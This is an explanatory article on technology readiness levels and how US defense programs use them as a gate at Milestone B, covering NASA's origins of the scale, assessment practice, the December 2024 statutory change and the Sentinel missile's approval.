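# Technology readiness levels as a gate for engineering development, and whether AI capability thresholds could do the same work

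## What technology readiness levels are and which decision they inform

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a rating, from 1 to 9, of how far a technology's developers have demonstrated that it works. At TRL 1, researchers have only reported a basic principle, and by TRL 9 the technology has worked in actual use. NASA, the US space agency, devised the scale in the 1970s, and the US Department of Defense endorsed it in 2001. The European Union and companies in industries from oil to consumer electronics now use it too.

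In US defense and space programs, technology readiness levels mainly inform the decision whether a project may stop developing technology and start engineering the product. For the largest defense programs, this decision is called Milestone B. It is a gate, a decision point that a project may not pass until it meets a stated condition. The condition concerns critical technologies, which are the new or newly applied technologies that a system needs to meet its requirements. An untried radar on a new aircraft would count as one, but a standard tire would not. Some developers of advanced AI models have since published similar policies that require stated safeguards or a halt when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

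### The nine levels

The definitions below follow the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary infrared sensor that warns a pilot of approaching missiles.

| TRL | Definition | The sensor at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Physicists publish measurements of a material that responds to infrared light |
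| 2 | Technology concept or application formulated | An engineer proposes, on paper, a missile-warning sensor that uses the material |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function, by analysis and experiment | One detector element shows the predicted sensitivity in a laboratory |
| 4 | Component or breadboard validation in a laboratory | Detector, lens, cooler and processor, wired together on a bench, produce an image |
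| 5 | Component or breadboard validation in a relevant environment | A better bench assembly works in a chamber that reproduces the cold and vibration of flight |
| 6 | Model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A prototype close to the final size and weight works under the same stresses |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | A prototype flies on a test aircraft and detects live targets |
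| 8 | Actual system completed and qualified through test | The final sensor, installed in the intended aircraft, passes its qualification tests |
| 9 | Actual system proven in successful missions | Squadrons fly missions with it |

A TRL rating applies to a technology in a particular use. The fuel cells that made electricity aboard the space shuttle were at TRL 9, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, but a proposed major improvement to them would start again at TRL 1. A proven device can also need to be reassessed when it is moved into new surroundings. NASA warns in its guidance that such moves often require further development, and that projects that overlook this may skimp on key steps.

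The steps between levels are also unequal. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), the NASA white paper that first described all nine levels in detail, estimates that reaching TRL 4 probably costs several times as much as reaching TRL 3, and that reaching TRL 5 probably costs several times as much as reaching TRL 4. TRL 8 is typically the most expensive. The numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them, so a technology at TRL 6 is not two-thirds of the way to use. Moving through the levels can take years even when development goes well. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that quiet some jet engines, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that the NASA manager who recounted it considered almost meteoric.

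### From the laboratory to the field

At higher levels of the scale, the test article more closely resembles the finished product, and the test conditions more closely resemble real use. Arguments about whether a program is ready for engineering development mostly concern TRL 4 to TRL 7.

At TRL 4, the basic pieces work together for the first time in a "breadboard", a working assembly that is not built to look like the product. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) describes one for an aircraft radio, with the parts attached to plywood and wired by hand. The inputs can also be simulated. In an example from Mankins, engineers test a new flight control method partly on a computer and partly on bench hardware, using signals that imitate those of a vehicle not yet built. Passing this level is evidence that the concept is sound, but very little evidence that the technology will fit in an aircraft or survive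 there.

At TRL 5, testing moves to a relevant environment, a set of test conditions that reproduces the important stresses of real use. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) advises assessors to base these conditions on the aspects of the operational environment that put the technology's success at risk. In Mankins's example of a new solar-cell material, engineers build the cells into an actual array, connect the power supplies and supporting structure, and test the assembled system in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. The chamber reproduces the vacuum, heat and light of spaceflight but not its other conditions.

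At TRL 6, a representative prototype replaces the breadboard, while the kind of test environment stays the same. Under GAO's guide, the prototype should be near the desired configuration in performance, weight and volume. Meeting this requirement can be difficult. For example, a sensor that works when its parts are spread over a bench may overheat once engineers pack them into a pod the size of a shoebox. Under the guide, the test record should also explain how the test conditions differed from operational ones and which problems remain before the next level.

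How much TRL 6 proves depends on which stresses engineers choose to test, and that choice takes judgment. Mankins gives the example of a spacecraft radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together, so the only relevant environment is space, and a prototype has to fly there to reach TRL 6. GAO's 1999 report treats space technologies in general as reaching TRL 6 through prototypes and ground tests. The two positions are compatible if ground equipment can reproduce the stresses that matter for most space hardware but not those that matter for the radiator. Testing fewer stresses makes the level easier to reach. If the engineers behind the imaginary missile-warning sensor left out vibration, they could report TRL 6 sooner, but the result would prove less.

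TRL 7 removes most of that discretion. The prototype matches or nearly matches the planned operational system, and it runs in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space, where it faces real operating stresses, including any that nobody anticipated. Some discretion remains, since GAO's example radio reaches TRL 7 aboard a stand-in for the intended aircraft and flies in the intended one only at TRL 8.

Demonstrations at the higher levels are expensive. Mankins puts the cost of TRL 7 at a significant fraction of that of TRL 8, and the cost of a ground-based TRL 6 demonstration at only a fraction of that of TRL 7. As of 1995, NASA had not always carried out TRL 7, and he would normally reserve it for technology that is both critical to the mission and relatively risky. He adds that the demonstrations at TRL 6 and TRL 7 serve the needs of research less than the confidence of the managers who must decide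 whether to continue.

### Origins at NASA and adoption by the Defense Department

The idea grew out of the checks that precede a flight. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) recounts that in 1969, NASA was planning space stations for the years after Apollo, and the planners suggested a "technology readiness review" to establish whether anyone could yet develop one. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974. NASA did not formally define its seven levels until 1989.

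The scale addressed frequent failures in handing new technology from NASA's research projects to the managers of later missions, who were supposed to adopt it. When NASA's management compared successful and failed transfers, Héder reports, it found that the successful research projects had carried their technology close to flight readiness, while the others had stopped earlier. In 1989, Sadin, Frederick Povinelli and Robert Rosen published a paper setting out the seven levels. It traced the need for them to "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about proof of readiness (quoted in Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015, *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*). A researcher with good laboratory results and a planner with a launch date could both say "ready" and mean different things. NASA's older labels (basic research, feasibility, development, demonstration)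 did little to expose the difference. With the levels, they could settle the dispute by checking what the team had tested and under what conditions.

The level NASA required on the 1989 scale depended on the technology. According to Héder, NASA would accept electronic circuitry for a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7. The scale originally ended at level 7, a system validated in space. John Mankins added levels 8 and 9, for the finished system and its record in use, and NASA was using all nine by 1991. His 1995 white paper supplied the descriptions, examples and relative costs.

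GAO's 1999 report linked immature technology to overruns in weapon programs. It recommended that the whole Department of Defense adopt TRLs, which the Air Force Research Laboratory already used, or something similar. The department formally endorsed TRLs in 2001 and produced its first assessment manual in 2003, according to its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023).

### Milestone B

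A US weapon program counts as a major defense acquisition program if its expected cost exceeds $1 billion for research, development and testing, or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. GAO counted 75 of them in its 2026 assessment. Such a program normally passes through a series of phases. At the milestone between one phase and the next, an official called the milestone decision authority grants or refuses approval. The first phase is a study of possible solutions to a military need. Milestone A opens the technology development phase, in which laboratories and contractors mature the candidate technologies and refine the requirements. Milestone B opens engineering and manufacturing development, in which the contractor completes the detailed design, integrates the parts, and builds and tests prototypes of the whole system. Milestone C opens production.

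The government's commitment to a program becomes large at Milestone B, because it signs its big development contracts around then. The program's first full cost estimate, which GAO uses to measure later cost growth, also generally dates from this point. Before Milestone B, a problem with a new technology occupies a small team of specialists, but afterwards it can delay a large number of engineers who are designing the rest of the system around that technology.

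Much of a design can depend on a single new technology, as the periscope of the Virginia-class submarine shows. A conventional periscope retracts into a space that runs down through every deck, so it practically determines where the control room goes. The Navy designed the Virginia class around a new type that doesn't need this space. GAO noted in 1999 that a failure of the new periscope would have forced a drastic redesign. The Navy had tested it at sea before making it a requirement.

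Industry experts consulted for the same report estimated that fixing a technology problem before product development saves ten times as much as fixing it afterwards. That figure is a rule of thumb, but it is plausible that earlier fixes save more, given how spending builds up. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who reviewed the company's research and development in 2008 and found that most projects had reached TRL 6 before committing 10 percent of their total funds. A gate at about TRL 6 therefore comes before most of the money is spent.

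If a critical technology falls short at this point, the program manager can, under GAO's guide, switch to a more mature alternative, negotiate a lower requirement with the users, or wait while the technology is matured further. The manager can also go ahead anyway, but must then finish developing the technology while engineering the product. The TRL alone does not determine which option is best. Defense officials who had worked with the scale told GAO in the 1990s that a lower level could be acceptable if the schedule and budget left room to catch up, and that a technology the whole program depended on might need a higher one.

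### TRL 6 or TRL 7

The laws, policies and audits contain two different standards for Milestone B. The test in the federal statute, as the Department of Defense quotes it in its 2023 guidebook, is whether the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". This wording gives no TRL number, and "relevant environment" appears in the definitions of both TRL 5 and TRL 6. But TRL 5 involves validating components and TRL 6 involves demonstrating a prototype, so the statute is usually read as requiring TRL 6. The department's own process map, in the version that Olechowski and colleagues reproduce, also calls for TRL 6 at Milestone B, with TRL 4 at Milestone A and TRL 7 at Milestone C.

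GAO wants TRL 7 one milestone earlier, at the start of product development. It took the benchmark from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which in the 1990s rated TRL 7 an acceptable risk for a program entering engineering and manufacturing development and anything lower a high risk. Most of the leading commercial firms that GAO studied at the time waited for the equivalent of TRL 8. The Defense Department's May 2003 policy partly followed GAO's recommendation by calling for demonstration in a relevant environment "or, preferably", an operational one. GAO accepted that wording when it closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO's own 2020 guide is also flexible, saying that technology has typically reached "at least a TRL 6 and preferably a TRL 7" when it moves into product development, but it warns that a project still below TRL 7 at its preliminary design review lacks a solid technical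 basis for its design.

The argument for requiring TRL 7 is that a program should discover unexpected problems in real use before it fixes a design and hires the workforce to build it. Its managers can then concentrate on making the parts work together. The drawback is that the program would have to pay for a near-final prototype and a realistic trial before it has approval to develop the product.

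GAO counts satellite technology as mature at TRL 6 because a more realistic test would require a launch. NASA's pass marks in 1989 also varied by technology, but they were based on what each technology had to do, so propulsion needed more proof than circuitry. GAO's exception is based on the difficulty of testing, which does not reduce the remaining risk. The statute has no such exception because it only requires demonstration in a relevant environment for any technology. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* applies that requirement to major space programs as well as other major programs.

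A technology can therefore meet the legal requirement and still fail GAO's audit. If the missile-warning sensor has passed its chamber tests as a prototype but has never flown, it is at TRL 6, which makes it ready for Milestone B under the statute but immature by GAO's standard. If the same sensor were flown on a satellite, with corresponding ground tests, GAO would call it mature.

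## How a technology readiness assessment is carried out

A technology readiness assessment (TRA) is a formal, evidence-based review in which a team of experts identifies a program's critical technologies and gives each one a TRL. GAO's 2020 guide, which drew on advice from more than 180 specialists, divides the work into five steps: planning the assessment and choosing the team, identifying the critical technologies, rating them, writing the report, and using the findings. The Department of Defense adopted these steps in its 2023 guidebook.

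Between milestones, a program manager may ask project staff to carry out a less formal TRA, rating their own technologies to see how development is going or whether the program is ready for a formal review. GAO encourages these "knowledge-building" assessments and lets managers shorten the procedure for them. Before a decision as large as Milestone B, it calls for the full procedure and an outside team.

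### Planning the assessment and choosing the team

The program manager or the technology's developer drafts a plan that covers the assessment's purpose, schedule and budget, and defines "critical technology" and each TRL. The plan should also set the standard of proof in advance, because a team that waited for the results could choose a standard to fit them. GAO suggests deciding how many tests a rating needs, whether the experts must watch the tests or can rely on written records, and how the report will treat disagreement.

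GAO generally recommends a team of three to five experts in the relevant fields. They can be retired or work at government laboratories, universities or federally funded research centers, but they cannot come from the program being assessed. The planning documents describe each member's qualifications, and members sign statements of independence. Program staff can attend as observers, because much of the value of a TRA comes from the discussion that leads to a rating.

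The manager whose program is under review often recruits the assessment team, which can compromise its independence. In a narrow field, everyone qualified may have some connection to the program. GAO's remedy is a separate review board, which checks the team's methods and can refer an unresolved dispute, with the evidence from both sides, to the officials who will make the decision. An approaching milestone can also set the assessment's end date regardless of how much work there is. A team in that position should add people or narrow the assessment's scope. If it can do neither, it should disclose that the schedule limited its analysis.

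### Identifying the critical technologies

The team usually starts its list of technologies to rate from the work breakdown structure, a document that divides the whole system into its parts and the tasks needed to produce them. For a chemical plant, a process diagram may serve better. A technology left off the list gets no rating, so careful work later can't correct the omission.

The program manager reviews the parts using two sets of questions. The technical questions cover whether a technology is new or modified, whether it will work in unfamiliar surroundings, and whether it has to perform beyond its original design. The programmatic questions cover whether it directly affects what the system must do, and whether gaps in understanding it could affect cost, schedule or performance. Under GAO's guide, a technology goes on the initial list if at least one answer in each set is "yes". The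 independent team then confirms or changes the list and records its reasons, including those for leaving technologies out. It also decides what the relevant environment is for each technology.

Familiarity with a technology is a common reason for failing to identify it as critical. In 2002, GAO reviewed the Crusader, an artillery system the Army began developing in 1994, and found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the critical technologies and had missed some of them. The Defense Department attributed the omissions partly to the Army's long experience with some of the technologies, but a new use can make a proven technology critical again.

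A similar omission affected the Columbia class, a Navy program to build 12 ballistic missile submarines for $126 billion. The Navy conducted a TRA in 2015, and GAO concluded two years later that the Navy had understated the technical risk by not identifying several technologies as critical. Congress may therefore not have known the full risk as it committed more and more money. A list of critical technologies can also be too long, which takes resources away from those that most need work. GAO considers a list that is too short more dangerous because it can lead to the failure of the whole system.

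### Rating each technology

The team first agrees with the program manager on what evidence each TRL requires. It then establishes what the engineers tested, under what conditions, and how the test article performed. It reads requirements, drawings and test reports, and interviews the officials who ran the tests. GAO wants tests repeated enough times, with consistent results, to reach statistical significance, although validated computer models can supplement physical tests. If the evidence is insufficient, the team asks for more. Occasionally it can't assign a level because the test was too unlike real use.

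What counts as a relevant environment varies widely between technologies, and the Department of Defense's 2023 guidebook gives several examples. A missile's guidance sensor normally has to be carried in flight to reach TRL 5, because motion almost always matters. If it doesn't, a test on a tower overlooking a target might be enough. For TRL 6, the sensor normally has to work on a prototype or stand-in missile. A fuze can reach TRL 6 only in a flight test, because the test must include the mechanism that arms the warhead. Helmet-mounted displays reached TRL 6 in trials with armored-vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots, but an infantry version would need a trial with soldiers in the field to reach TRL 7.

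The department warns that, for spacecraft, passing the standard tests for vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures does not count as the demonstration that TRL 6 requires, presumably because hardware can survive these conditions without working in them.

Errors at this step often come from loose definitions. "Relevant environment" means different things in different organizations, so two honest teams can rate the same evidence differently. To make ratings more consistent, some agencies use TRL calculators, which are standard questionnaires that produce a level from the answers. The experts GAO consulted disagreed about these calculators because a questionnaire makes the process repeatable but can encourage people to tick boxes without thinking.

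An assessment can also be wrong when testing is too limited. A weather-satellite program run by the Defense and Commerce departments started with only 1 of its 14 critical technologies mature. After more testing, the contractor found that one technology was less mature than anyone had thought.

### Writing the report and using the findings

The report gives a TRL for each critical technology and cites the supporting evidence by chapter or page. The program manager checks it for factual errors, and a senior official then replies in writing. An official who disagrees with a rating has to supply evidence, and the report includes both views.

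The factual check is necessary, but it also lets a manager argue for a higher rating. GAO mentions anecdotal reports that managers and developers have influenced ratings because of budget or schedule pressure. GAO asks for a log of every correction and how the team resolved it, which should make improper changes easier to notice.

Decision makers need the report well before the milestone, but a rating goes out of date. The experts who advised GAO put its useful life at one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. The test results remain true after that, but the design or the requirements may have changed.

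For any technology below the target level, GAO wants the program to update its estimates of risk, cost and schedule. GAO calls it unacceptable to find that a technology is immature and then assume it will mature on time. A favorable finding can also be useful. In 2019 an independent Navy team assessed two contractors' prototypes for a radar-jamming pod and found that the technology was available, which helped the Navy choose a faster way to develop the pod.

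### A worked example

Suppose the imaginary missile-warning sensor is now part of a larger system that also aims a laser at an approaching missile to blind it. The assessment team identifies four critical technologies.

| Critical technology | Best evidence so far | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared detector | A prototype detected live targets from a test aircraft | 7 |
| Detector cooler | The cooler held its temperature on the same flights | 7 |
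| Tracking processor and its software | A near-final unit followed simulated missiles in a vibration chamber | 6 |
| Laser | Parts wired together on a bench produced a strong enough beam | 4 |

The average is (7 + 7 + 6 + 4) / 4 = 6, which appears to meet the usual reading of the Milestone B standard. But nobody has shown that the laser can survive flight or fit inside the aircraft.

The average misleads partly because TRLs form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the levels. A rival program whose four technologies are all at TRL 6 has the same average as this one, 6. An analyst who regards a flight test as a very large step might score TRL 7 as 10, TRL 8 as 11 and TRL 9 as 12. This program would then average 7.5, and the rival would still average 6. A second analyst who thinks that bench work proves little might score the four lowest levels as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and leave the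 others alone. This program would then average 5.5, below the rival. Both analysts keep the levels in the correct order, so nothing in the definitions favors one scoring over the other. Under any scoring that keeps that order, the weakest technology in this program is a bench-tested laser, and the weakest in the rival is a prototype proven in a relevant environment.

Averaging the ratings would be misleading even if the levels were equally spaced, because the system needs all four technologies, and a well-proven detector can't compensate for a laser that doesn't work. GAO therefore gives a group of technologies the lowest TRL in the group. The report still has to list every rating, because a program with one technology at TRL 4 has less work ahead of it than a program with four at that level. The rule also makes the list of critical technologies more important, because wrongly leaving out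 the laser would raise the lowest rating from 4 to 6 without any new testing.

The manager could respond with a technology maturation plan, which sets out the work, time and money needed to raise the laser's TRL. The first task might be to run a sturdier bench version under flight-like cold and vibration, for TRL 5. Engineers could then build a prototype close to the final size and weight and test it under the same conditions, for TRL 6. The plan would specify the result needed to claim each level, and when the manager would abandon the laser and use something else. The laser remains at TRL 4 until it passes the TRL 5 test.

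Substituting an older, heavier laser could be quicker. If that laser had already flown on a similar aircraft, and the team found that its record applied here, they might rate it TRL 7. The lowest rating would then be the processor's TRL 6, which meets the usual reading of the statute but not GAO's standard of TRL 7. The extra weight might require a new mounting, and the team would have to consider whether that was a critical technology.

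The manager could also ask the users to relax the requirement. They might accept protection at a shorter range, which a weaker, better-proven laser could provide, or take a first version that only warns the pilot. With the warning-only version, the laser would no longer be critical and the lowest rating would again be 6. The program could proceed sooner, but the aircraft would have less protection.

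The Navy used substitute technologies on the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft. None of its first four critical technologies was mature when development began in 2004, but the program had identified a mature backup for each. After a technology readiness assessment in 2006 found the original technologies still immature, the program changed all four. The contract cost still rose by $1.2 billion, and the contractors estimated a delay of 7 to 14 months. The Government Accountability Office credited the program with reducing its risk, although nobody could calculate what keeping the original technologies would have cost.

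### Who assesses whom

Program managers and contractors often benefit from a high rating. A manager needs funding and support, which may depend on the promised performance of a new technology, and a contractor wants to win the contract. The Defense Department has tried several ways to keep these interests from influencing the ratings.

In its 2009 deskbook, the Department of Defense assigned the technology readiness assessment (TRA) to an independent review team of subject matter experts. At the time, it required a TRA at both Milestone B and Milestone C. According to *The New Technology Readiness Assessment (TRAs) Process* (Mandelbaum, 2009), the largest programs submitted theirs to the Pentagon's research directorate.

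The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Guidance* (2011) made the program manager responsible for the assessment, with help from independent experts. The acquisition chief of the military service approved the manager's plan. The assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering then reviewed the finished report and gave an independent assessment to the milestone decision authority. The independent check therefore came mainly after the manager had produced the ratings.

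Frank Kendall, then the under secretary of defense in charge of acquisition, wrote in a 2013 article, "The Trouble With TRLs", that he had revised the process to give program managers more responsibility because he expected them to understand their programs' technical risks in depth. He later included the article in his book *Getting Defense Acquisition Right*. A manager who leaves the subject to outside experts may not know what to do with their findings. But under the 2011 arrangement, managers were also judging the progress of their own programs.

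Since 2017, US law has required an independent technical risk assessment (ITRA) for major defense programs before Milestone B and again before production decisions. An ITRA covers technical risk as a whole, whereas a TRA may leave out matters such as reliability, safety, manufacturing and the demands on human operators. The *Independent Technical Risk Assessment Execution Guidance* (2020), issued by the office of the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, sets out the procedure.

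The Department of Defense said in 2023 that a program undergoing an ITRA doesn't have to write a separate TRA report, but must still assess and document the maturity of every critical technology. The ITRA team can use that material in its review. The under secretary's office gives its assessment to the milestone decision authority, who decides whether the technology has met the standard. If it hasn't, this official can defer the milestone, or can evaluate the manager's plan for reducing the risk and decide whether to grant a waiver, which is formal permission to pass a gate without meeting its condition. The department issued another edition of the guidebook in February 2025. MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government on defense acquisition, still linked to it as the TRL reference in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026).

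An outside team can correct a rating that is too high, but the team still depends on tests that the program and its contractors chose to run. Kendall commissioned a study of programs that built prototypes before engineering development. In most cases, the companies reported TRL 6 without reducing the risk in the product they intended to build. An independent team might have confirmed many of those ratings, since a prototype can pass its tests and still differ from the final design in ways that matter. Kendall didn't blame the companies, whose first priority was to win the competition. He thought the government should write the rules so that a company could win only by reducing risk in the final product.

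### What a TRL leaves out

Kendall objected that officials used TRLs as a substitute for professional judgment about risk, and he gave three examples from his own experience. In the first, a company had built several infrared arrays for a missile and flown them in a prototype against a realistic target. This appeared to satisfy TRL 6, but it didn't show whether a factory could make the arrays at an acceptable price, which depends on the yield, the share of manufactured arrays that work.

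Kendall's second example was a new ramp for moving vehicles between ships. Engineers had tested scale models in tanks and run simulations, but nobody had tried a full-size ramp in the rough seas it would face, so it fell short of TRL 6. But its materials and features were fairly conventional, and Kendall thought only an expert could say whether the remaining risk justified the cost of a full-size prototype before engineering development. His third example was a set of algorithms to combine data from many sensors on a strike aircraft. The aircraft had limited power, cooling and space, so the whole design depended on the algorithms reducing the computing load. He hoped nobody would accept "TRL 6" as sufficient reassurance about them.

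A TRL also doesn't show how hard the next level will be to reach. One technology at TRL 5 may need six months to reach TRL 6, while another may need six years. GAO acknowledges this and points managers to the maturation plan and other tools. One of these tools, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, estimates what work the next step requires, its cost and duration, and the chance that it can't be done. Mankins proposed a simpler five-level scale of difficulty.

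Rating technologies separately can also miss problems that appear when they are combined. In the worked example, the detector and the laser could each reach TRL 7 in separate flights, but heat from the laser could then blur the detector's image when they shared a pod. Many of the experts GAO consulted thought the upper TRLs already covered integration, because they require demonstrating a technology within a system in its intended environment. Others doubted that rating a few critical technologies could show whether a system with many parts was ready.

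In 2006 a laboratory at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a system readiness level, calculated from the TRLs of a system's technologies and an integration readiness level for each connection between them. Rating the connections is useful in itself because it makes engineers look at them. But adding or multiplying levels assumes that the distances between them are meaningful, which is the same problem as with averaging 7, 7, 6 and 4. GAO noted in 2020 that several programs had used the method successfully, though it had a much shorter record than TRAs.

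Software is the hardest technology to rate on the scale. Unlike a prototype radar, it has no physical properties to measure, and its developers may revise it every few weeks. Managers also overlook it when they list critical technologies, particularly if the code is reused from another system. Testing a device also tests the software built into it, but standalone software has no such test, and GAO described the methods for assessing it as still evolving.

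The Department of Defense has adapted the TRL definitions for software. At TRL 6, software must perform on realistic problems at full scale, and at TRL 7 it must also handle real users, heavy loads, security demands and imperfect communications. GAO advises putting a software engineer on the team and agreeing on the evidence beforehand. These measures help, but MITRE's 2026 packet still listed a separate software readiness scale as "coming soon".

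People who use TRLs at work report many of the same difficulties. In a 2015 study based at MIT, Olechowski and colleagues interviewed employees of seven organizations and identified 15 problems, which they grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and assessment validity. Interviews of this kind can show which problems occur, but not how common they are or how much they cost.

Defense organizations have responded to the gaps mainly by adding scales. Manufacturing readiness levels, which run from 1 to 10, rate whether a factory can produce a technology, so they address the problem with Kendall's infrared arrays. In *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the Department of Defense announced a scale for how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. MITRE's *TMaF Overview* (2025) describes a framework for moving inventions from laboratories to military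 units. By 2026 the framework combined TRLs and manufacturing levels with ratings for how committed buyers are, whether a funded requirement exists, and how willing troops are to adopt the technology.

Each addition covers something that TRLs omit, but an official still can't determine from a longer set of scores how much risk to accept. Kendall observed that a bureaucrat can determine whether a technology meets the definition of TRL 6, but it takes a competent engineer to judge whether the technology is too risky to use. He meant this as a criticism, but it is also why TRLs are useful to outsiders. Legislators and auditors who couldn't second-guess an engineer's opinion of a laser can still find out whether anyone has tested a prototype.

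## The Milestone B technology rule in US law and the Sentinel missile

In January 2006, Congress barred major defense programs from passing Milestone B unless the milestone decision authority certified that their technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment" or granted a waiver. In December 2024, Congress changed that condition into one of several factors the authority must consider. The rule is now section 4252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, and its amendment notes record each change.

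The Air Force's Sentinel nuclear missile received Milestone B approval in 2020, when the certification was still required. The Department of Defense rescinded the approval in 2024, after the estimated cost roughly doubled. The Air Force has been aiming for a second approval in December 2026, which would come under the looser wording.

### Certification and waiver, 2006 to 2024

A certification is a signed statement that a condition is true. The law barred the milestone decision authority from delegating it, so that official had to sign it personally. An official who certified a technology that did not meet the condition would have left a false statement on file.

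Congress tightened the rule several times over the next decade. In January 2008, it required program managers to report immediately any change after approval that undermined the basis for a program's certification. The official could then withdraw the certification or rescind the approval.

The original rule did not specify whose technical judgment the official should rely on, but a law of May 2009 required an independent review by the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering. The same law required the official to review a waived program at least once a year until it met every condition. Until then, any budget request or cost report for the program had to state "prominently and clearly" that the program did not fully satisfy the requirements. In 2011, Congress relaxed the annual review for some programs that had already overrun badly, if it was too late to meet the waived condition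 and the official had dealt with the underlying problem in another way.

In December 2016, Congress replaced the research office's review with a broader one, the independent technical risk assessment (ITRA). It also required a summary report to Congress within 15 days of each approval. The report had to identify any critical technology that nobody had successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment.

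FindLaw, a legal reference website, reproduces the rule as it stood in January 2024, near the end of this period. The official could waive the technology certification only after finding that the department would otherwise be "unable to meet critical national security objectives". That standard is demanding, but the official who wanted to approve the program also decided whether it was met. Congress received the reasons in writing within 30 days but had no vote on the waiver.

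There seems to be no public count of these waivers. The law required the department to send each one to the defense committees of Congress, but not to publish a total. An outsider could have compiled a total from the labels in the budget documents, at least for programs whose budgets were not secret. Without a count, it is hard to tell how often the rule stopped a program, how often officials waived it, and how often program managers delayed a milestone because they expected to fail.

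### The change of December 2024

Section 807 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 (Public Law 118-159) rewrote most of the rule. The main differences are as follows.

| Subject | Before December 2024 | After December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The official certifies that it "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment" | The official confirms having considered this as a factor |
| Basis for the finding | An ITRA | Section 4252 names none |
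| Exceptions | A waiver for critical national security objectives | No waiver clause |
| Delegation | Forbidden | No ban in section 4252 |
| Waived programs | Yearly review, and a label in budget documents | No equivalent |
| Notice to Congress within 15 days | A summary that identifies undemonstrated critical technologies | The written record of the decision |
| Rescission | Allowed if the approval is no longer valid | Still allowed |

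Under the more natural reading of the new wording, an official can weigh a missing demonstration against other matters and approve the program anyway. A program may not receive approval until the official "confirms the following factors were considered". The section's title now refers to "factors to be considered", where the old one referred to a "certification required". The written record of the decision must also state that the official considered the factors, but it need not state that the program satisfied them. The wording is slightly awkward, however, because the listed factors are statements of fact, including the old phrase about demonstration in a relevant environment. A strict reader could argue that nobody can consider a fact that isn't true, so the technology must still have passed its tests.

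This also explains why the waiver clause disappeared. An official needs a waiver to proceed without meeting a condition, but not when the law only requires the official to consider a factor.

Before granting approval, the official must still ensure that there is enough information about the program to justify engineering development, that the program is affordable after suitable trade-offs, and that there are sound plans for reaching production. Section 4272 of the U.S. Code still requires an ITRA before any Milestone B decision, and the ITRA must identify critical technologies that have not been successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. But the 2024 act removed the ITRA before Milestone A, which was meant to identify the technologies that needed work. The first compulsory ITRA therefore now comes at the end of the technology development phase, when a program has less time to act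 on it.

The imaginary missile-warning system has a laser at TRL 4. Under the old rule, the ITRA would have identified the laser as undemonstrated, so the official could not have certified the technology. The official could have either postponed the milestone until the laser reached TRL 6 or used a waiver. A waiver required telling Congress why national security made it necessary and labeling the program in every budget request until the laser reached that level.

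Under the new rule, the ITRA would still identify the laser. The official could read the assessment, decide that the risk was acceptable, record that he or she had considered the factor, and approve the program. Congress would receive that record within 15 days, but the record would not have to mention the laser. A committee could learn about the laser by requesting the underlying documents, which the official would have to supply.

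This comparison uses the section's wording as of August 2025. GAO lists the defense act for fiscal year 2026 among the measures behind the department's latest acquisition reforms, and that act or a later one may have changed the section again. Milestone B still exists, as the Air Force spent 2026 preparing Sentinel for it.

### Speed and paperwork against a binding condition

The reformers wanted faster decisions with less paperwork. Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*, published when President Biden signed the act, describes the milestone changes as streamlining. The act also made permanent two faster routes for buying prototypes and software, and programs on those routes can avoid Milestone B.

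The rule grew from seven items in January 2006 to 20 by 2021, although one applied only to spacecraft and another only to ships. For example, the official had to determine in writing that the program had a plan for the cost of any cryptographic equipment that lost its certification during production. The 2024 act dropped that item but left 15 factors and the three general duties, so the list is not much shorter. Most of any time saved probably comes from the weaker commitment attached to each item, because staff need less evidence to show that an official considered a subject than to protect an official who signs a certification.

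A binding condition can also lead to a poor decision by overriding engineering judgment, as it could with Kendall's ship ramp, which was fairly conventional but short of TRL 6. Before 2024, an official who wanted to approve such a program had to pay for a full-size prototype first or claim that critical national security objectives were at stake. Now an official who thinks the remaining risk is small can give that as the reason for approval.

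The objection is that a condition matters most when the official wants to go ahead anyway. An official who already thinks a technology is too risky will refuse approval under either wording. But under the old wording, an official under pressure from a schedule, a contractor or a military service had to obtain the demonstration or justify a waiver to Congress. Now that official can approve the program after due consideration. Section 4252 also no longer bans delegation, so the most senior official doesn't have to make the judgment personally.

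The loss of automatic disclosure may matter more than the loss of the condition. Officials could always waive the condition on grounds they judged themselves, but Congress learned from each waiver that a program had passed Milestone B with immature technology (here, below TRL 6), and it continued to see this in the budget label. Congress can still get this information, but a committee now has to suspect a problem and ask.

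### Sentinel's first approval

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile that the United States has deployed for more than 50 years. The contractor is Northrop Grumman. The program covers a new missile, new command and control equipment, and the ground facilities, including 450 launch silos across the Great Plains. It passed Milestone B in September 2020.

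The rule in force at the time is in the 2020 edition of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Major defense acquisition programs* and its old number, 2366b. The official had to certify, based on an independent technical risk assessment, that the technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment, or waive the requirement. Neither the TRLs behind the decision nor any waiver appears to be public.

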